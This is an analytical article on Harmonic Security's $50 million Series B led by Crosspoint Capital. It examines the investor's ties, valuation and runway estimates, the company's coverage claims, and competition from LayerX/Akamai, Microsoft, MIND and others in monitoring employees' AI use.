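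Many of Crosspoint's other deals involved much larger companies. It bought Absolute Software, which secures laptops and other devices, for about $870 million including debt (Cooley, *Absolute Software Announces $870 Million Acquisition by Crosspoint Capital*, 2023). Mergr's *Crosspoint Capital Partners Mergers and Acquisitions Summary* also lists Forescout ($1.9 billion), ExtraHop ($900 million) and McAfee ($14 billion). These prices are for whole companies. McAfee's was more than ten times the size of Crosspoint's first fund, so Crosspoint could have paid only a small part of it. Crosspoint also co-owns DigiCert, a website security company. Clark and his partner Hugh Thompson joined DigiCert's board when DigiCert (2021) announced the investment.

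Crosspoint had a connection to Harmonic long before the Series B. In March 2022 it bought a "significant interest" in the RSA Conference, an annual security event that regularly attracts more than 40,000 people (Clearlake, 2022). Clearlake, another investment firm, also invested in the conference. Thompson had already chaired the conference's programme committee for 13 years.

The conference runs a contest called Innovation Sandbox, in which ten young companies present their products to judges. The judges also choose these finalists, VentureBeat reports in an article sponsored by the conference. Harmonic Security was a finalist in 2024, so Crosspoint had a good opportunity to get to know it more than two years before investing, but there is no public evidence that the contest led to the deal.

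Since 2025, every finalist has had to accept $5 million from Crosspoint's affiliates. SecurityWeek's *RSA's Innovation Sandbox* explains that the money comes as a SAFE, an agreement that turns into shares at the company's next funding round. Harmonic competed in 2024, before this rule applied, and its earlier funding announcements do not mention Crosspoint.

### A second bet on the same problem

Less than a month before Harmonic's announcement, Crosspoint led a $72 million Series B for MIND, which sells data loss prevention software. Shulman (2026) reports in *Our next milestone will be a billion-dollar valuation* that Crosspoint put in about $35 million. Shulman calls this Crosspoint's first investment in an Israeli company, but MIND had already named Crosspoint as a co-leader of its previous round.

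MIND and Harmonic overlap quite a lot. When Frost & Sullivan (2026) gave MIND an award, it described how MIND can stop employees from putting sensitive data into AI prompts and restrict them to approved AI tools. MIND also uses small language models, along with text rules and larger models. But it also protects data in email, shared files and other business software, while Harmonic concentrates on AI.

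Crosspoint may think the two companies will appeal to different buyers, or it may want a stake in both approaches because it can't tell which will win. It could also try to merge them later, though neither company has announced such a plan. The arrangement has a drawback for Harmonic, because its newest large investor also profits if a customer chooses MIND.

### What might Harmonic be worth?

Harmonic hasn't disclosed the size of the stake it sold for $50 million. A 25% stake, for example, would value the whole company at $200 million after the round, and a 15% stake would value it at about $333 million. MIND's round gives some support for this range. Globes' *Israeli data loss prevention co MIND raises $72m* (2026) reports an estimated valuation of $300 million, so if that includes the new money, investors bought 24% of MIND.

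MIND's figures also allow a rough estimate of Harmonic's value from its headcount. MIND had 70 employees and annual revenue of about $10 million, or $143,000 per employee. If Harmonic's 90 employees brought in as much each, its revenue would be about $13 million. Investors valued MIND at 30 times its revenue, and Akamai paid about 20 times LayerX's expected recurring revenue. At those multiples, Harmonic would be worth roughly $260 million to $390 million.

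That estimate overlaps with the first range, but it depends heavily on the assumed revenue. If Harmonic earned half as much per employee as MIND, the estimate would fall to between $130 million and $195 million, and a $50 million investment would buy more than a quarter of the company.

The number of staff also gives a rough idea of how long the money could last. At an assumed $250,000 per person a year, including salaries, offices and computing, 90 employees would cost $22.5 million a year. The $50 million would then last a little over two years without revenue, or four years with $10 million a year from customers. If Harmonic doubled its staff immediately and had no revenue, the money would run out in about 13 months.

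Harmonic has paying customers and plans to hire, so neither extreme is likely. Two or three years would give it time to show stronger sales before it had to raise money again or find a buyer.

### How much do "millions of employees" use the software?

Harmonic claims to cover millions of employees, which seems surprisingly high given its research data. Its 2025 dataset contains about 22.5 million prompts and files. Across two million employees, that would be about 11 each for the year.

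Growth could explain much of the gap, since the company claimed to cover only hundreds of thousands of employees in January 2026. If it covered 300,000, the dataset would contain about 75 prompts and files per person, or six a month, which is more plausible for a workforce where many people rarely use AI.

The annual dataset may also leave out much of what Harmonic's software checked. It covers only browsers, and it could be a selection, as Harmonic's studies of the second and third quarters of 2025 appear to have been. Those studies used only about 4 million prompts and files in total. If those counts were complete, the other two quarters would have to account for more than 18 million.

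The newer figure may also count everyone on the customers' payrolls. Harmonic's May 2026 study gives some reason to suspect this. Organisations in the study averaged 34.6 hours of AI use a day across six major tools. If Harmonic's 100 or so customers covered two million people, the average customer would have 20,000 employees, and 34.6 hours would be about six seconds a day per employee. The study's 19 or so organisations may have been much smaller than the average customer. If they weren't, it is very unlikely that most of the covered employees were using those tools under Harmonic's monitoring.

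The difference matters to an investor because a customer that pays for 50,000 employees but has installed the software for only 5,000 could ask for a much smaller contract at renewal.

### Is $50 million a lot for an AI security company?

Several AI security companies raised more than Harmonic in 2026:

| Company | Date | Round | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENEX.AI | March | $250 million Series B | AI-assisted investigation of security alerts |
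| Ent Security | June | $100 million seed | Software on work computers that tries to prevent attacks |
| HiddenLayer | September | $100 million Series B | Protection for AI systems and coding agents |
| MIND | September | $72 million Series B | Data loss prevention |
| Harmonic Security | October | $50 million Series B | Monitoring and control of employees' AI use |

Ent is the most striking comparison because it raised twice as much in its first announced round as Harmonic did in its third. Its founders had built the security company RiskIQ and worked on Microsoft's Security Copilot. Like Harmonic, Ent relies on small AI models. *Ent Security raises $100M to bring prevention back to cyber* (Dina, 2026) reports that Crosspoint also invested in Ent. By October, Crosspoint had therefore backed at least three companies that use small AI models to monitor or protect employees' work.

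HiddenLayer is a less direct comparison. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend its new funding on protecting AI coding agents while they run. A company might buy HiddenLayer to protect an AI system it has built, and Harmonic to control what its employees send to AI systems built by others. The two products overlap more when an employee's coding agent handles company data.

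Security investors also have plenty of money to spend. In November 2026 the venture firm Ballistic Ventures was seeking up to $490 million for two new funds, less than three years after closing a $360 million fund (Didymus, 2026, *Ballistic Ventures eyes up to $490m across two new cybersecurity funds*). A month later Cyberstarts had raised $460 million for two funds that invest in growing security companies (Didymus, 2026, *Cyberstarts nears $2bn fundraising milestone with $460m haul*). Specialist funds like these have to invest in security companies. A large round therefore partly reflects competition among investors and is weaker evidence of a company's quality than it would be if money were scarce.

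### Who else wants to control employees' AI use?

Network security companies such as Netskope and Zscaler already inspect much of their customers' internet traffic, so they can add AI controls to products those customers have already bought. Harmonic Security argues that some network security vendors offer AI controls for only a few well-known sites, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and have to build a separate integration for each. It doesn't name the vendors or give test results.

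Microsoft supplies many large companies with their operating system, browser and office software. Its Purview products can stop employees from pasting or uploading sensitive data to AI websites, and Microsoft includes them in its most expensive standard business licence. A company that already has this licence would need a good reason to pay Harmonic as well, which might be that many of its staff use Macs, other browsers or AI tools that Microsoft's controls handle less well.

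Browser security companies are Harmonic's most direct rivals. LayerX's browser extension, like Harmonic's, can read a prompt on a personal account before the employee sends it. Akamai has renamed LayerX's product Workforce Protector and extended it to Microsoft's Edge for Business browser on company-managed phones, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai brings security extension to Microsoft Edge for Business on mobile*. This could close off one of the easiest ways around a block on a laptop, but it doesn't cover employees' private phones.

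AI providers are competitors as well as suppliers, because they offer business customers their own records of employees' AI use. A small company that uses only Claude might decide that Anthropic's records and settings are enough, though they can't show what its staff do in ChatGPT.

### What do buyers pay for such companies?

Akamai's purchase of LayerX is the best guide to what a company like Harmonic might sell for. Akamai (2026) expected LayerX to have about $10 million in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year and the deal to reduce Akamai's adjusted earnings by about $0.12 per share in 2026. It was therefore buying LayerX for what the technology could add to its other products, not for immediate profit.

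LayerX's investors seem to have done well when Akamai bought the company. It had raised $37 million a year earlier at a valuation of $62 million, according to PitchBook figures in Globes' *Akamai buys Israeli browser security co LayerX* (2026). If the $62 million included the new money, the investors had bought about 60% of the company, which would be unusually high for a venture round. It may instead be the value before they invested, in which case LayerX was worth $99 million after the round and Akamai paid about twice that.

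Harmonic's new investors probably paid a much higher price. Suppose the company was worth $250 million after the round, so $50 million bought 20%. In a sale for $205 million, a 20% stake would bring only $41 million. Venture investors usually negotiate the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, so they might recover the full $50 million, but they would make no profit. To triple their money, they would need a sale for $750 million, or more if later rounds reduced their share.

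Buyers have paid such prices for other security companies. BriefGlance's *RSAC Names 10 Cybersecurity Startups as Innovation Sandbox Finalists* lists Veeam's $1.725 billion purchase of Securiti AI and Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, both announced in 2025. But Securiti sold a wider range of data security and privacy products, and Wiz protects companies' cloud systems, a much larger business. In August 2025, the security company SentinelOne announced that it would buy Prompt Security, a closer match that also monitored employees' AI use.

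Interest from buyers continued into 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes bringing AI tools in-house as a defining theme of much of the year's dealmaking. This helps Harmonic's chances of finding a buyer, but each company that buys a rival has less need to buy Harmonic. Specialists that rely on partnerships also risk seeing a partner buy a competitor. In September 2025, Akamai agreed to build Seraphic's browser controls into its products (Akamai, *Smarter Security*, 2025). Eight months later, it agreed to buy LayerX.

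### Can a specialist keep its lead?

Harmonic's main argument for a specialist is that it can cover every AI tool, not just the well-known ones. Harmonic says employees at the average company used 23 new AI tools in the second quarter of 2025. A competitor that has to build a separate integration for each site would struggle to keep up.

Yet Harmonic's own data makes this coverage look less valuable. Six tools received 92.6% of the exposures it found in 2025, so a rival that handled only those six well could catch most of them. The other 7.4% amounts to about 43,000 exposures, and some may be serious, such as a merger contract pasted into an obscure translation tool. But a buyer has to decide whether catching them is worth the price of another product, especially if the buyer could block most of the smaller tools instead. Harmonic warns customers that they "can't just block the rest", but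 its argument depends on how many employees would lose something useful.

Nearly half of the workplace AI conversations in LayerX's data take place in personal accounts, which is a stronger reason to buy from a company other than an AI provider. Gomez (2026) reports in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* that more than 14% of conversations involved free or basic personal subscriptions. An independent company can monitor these accounts and compare use across ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Akamai, Harmonic's closest rival, can also do this, so it doesn't give Harmonic an advantage over Akamai.

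Harmonic's models may be harder to match. Paterson says developing them from the start gives the company a unique insight into how businesses use AI. But the Tata researchers needed only 1,500 queries to train small models that worked well, and MIND and Ent use small models too. Because Harmonic promises not to train AI models on its customers' content, the millions of prompts passing through its software don't automatically give it better training data than its competitors.

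The most serious threat is that customers will accept a slightly worse detector if it comes with something they already buy. Suppose Harmonic catches 95% of sensitive prompts and a network company's add-on catches 85%. A law firm might pay for the difference, but a retailer with fewer secrets might prefer one supplier, one contract and one set of alerts. The analyst firm Forrester wrote in *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025) that the year's Innovation Sandbox finalists seemed more like "glorified features" than fully developed companies. Harmonic wasn't in that group, but a larger company can add prompt checking as a feature.

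Some specialists do remain independent, including earlier finalists Abnormal, Axonius and Yubico, according to Forrester. Usage Intelligence may be Harmonic's best chance of joining them, since it gives customers a reason to keep the software even if another supplier offers adequate blocking. Its weakness is that AI providers and office software companies can also report how employees use their tools.

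AI agents could bring Harmonic more customers. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which half of organisations were testing agents and 24% were already using them in production. Other companies see the same demand. Geordie AI, which finds and monitors agents, won the 2026 RSAC Innovation Sandbox contest. On 1 December Akamai introduced a product that looks for agents on employees' devices and in major cloud services, and it plans to start selling the product in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Akamai Introduces Agent Security Tool for Enterprise AI Oversight* (2026).

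Agents also make Harmonic more dependent on AI providers. To monitor an agent that runs on a provider's servers, Harmonic needs connectors or records, such as those available through the Claude Compliance API, and the provider decides what they include. Anthropic could also offer more of the analysis itself. If employees give these agents more of their work, Harmonic will have to persuade customers to pay for its analysis of records that competitors can also get.
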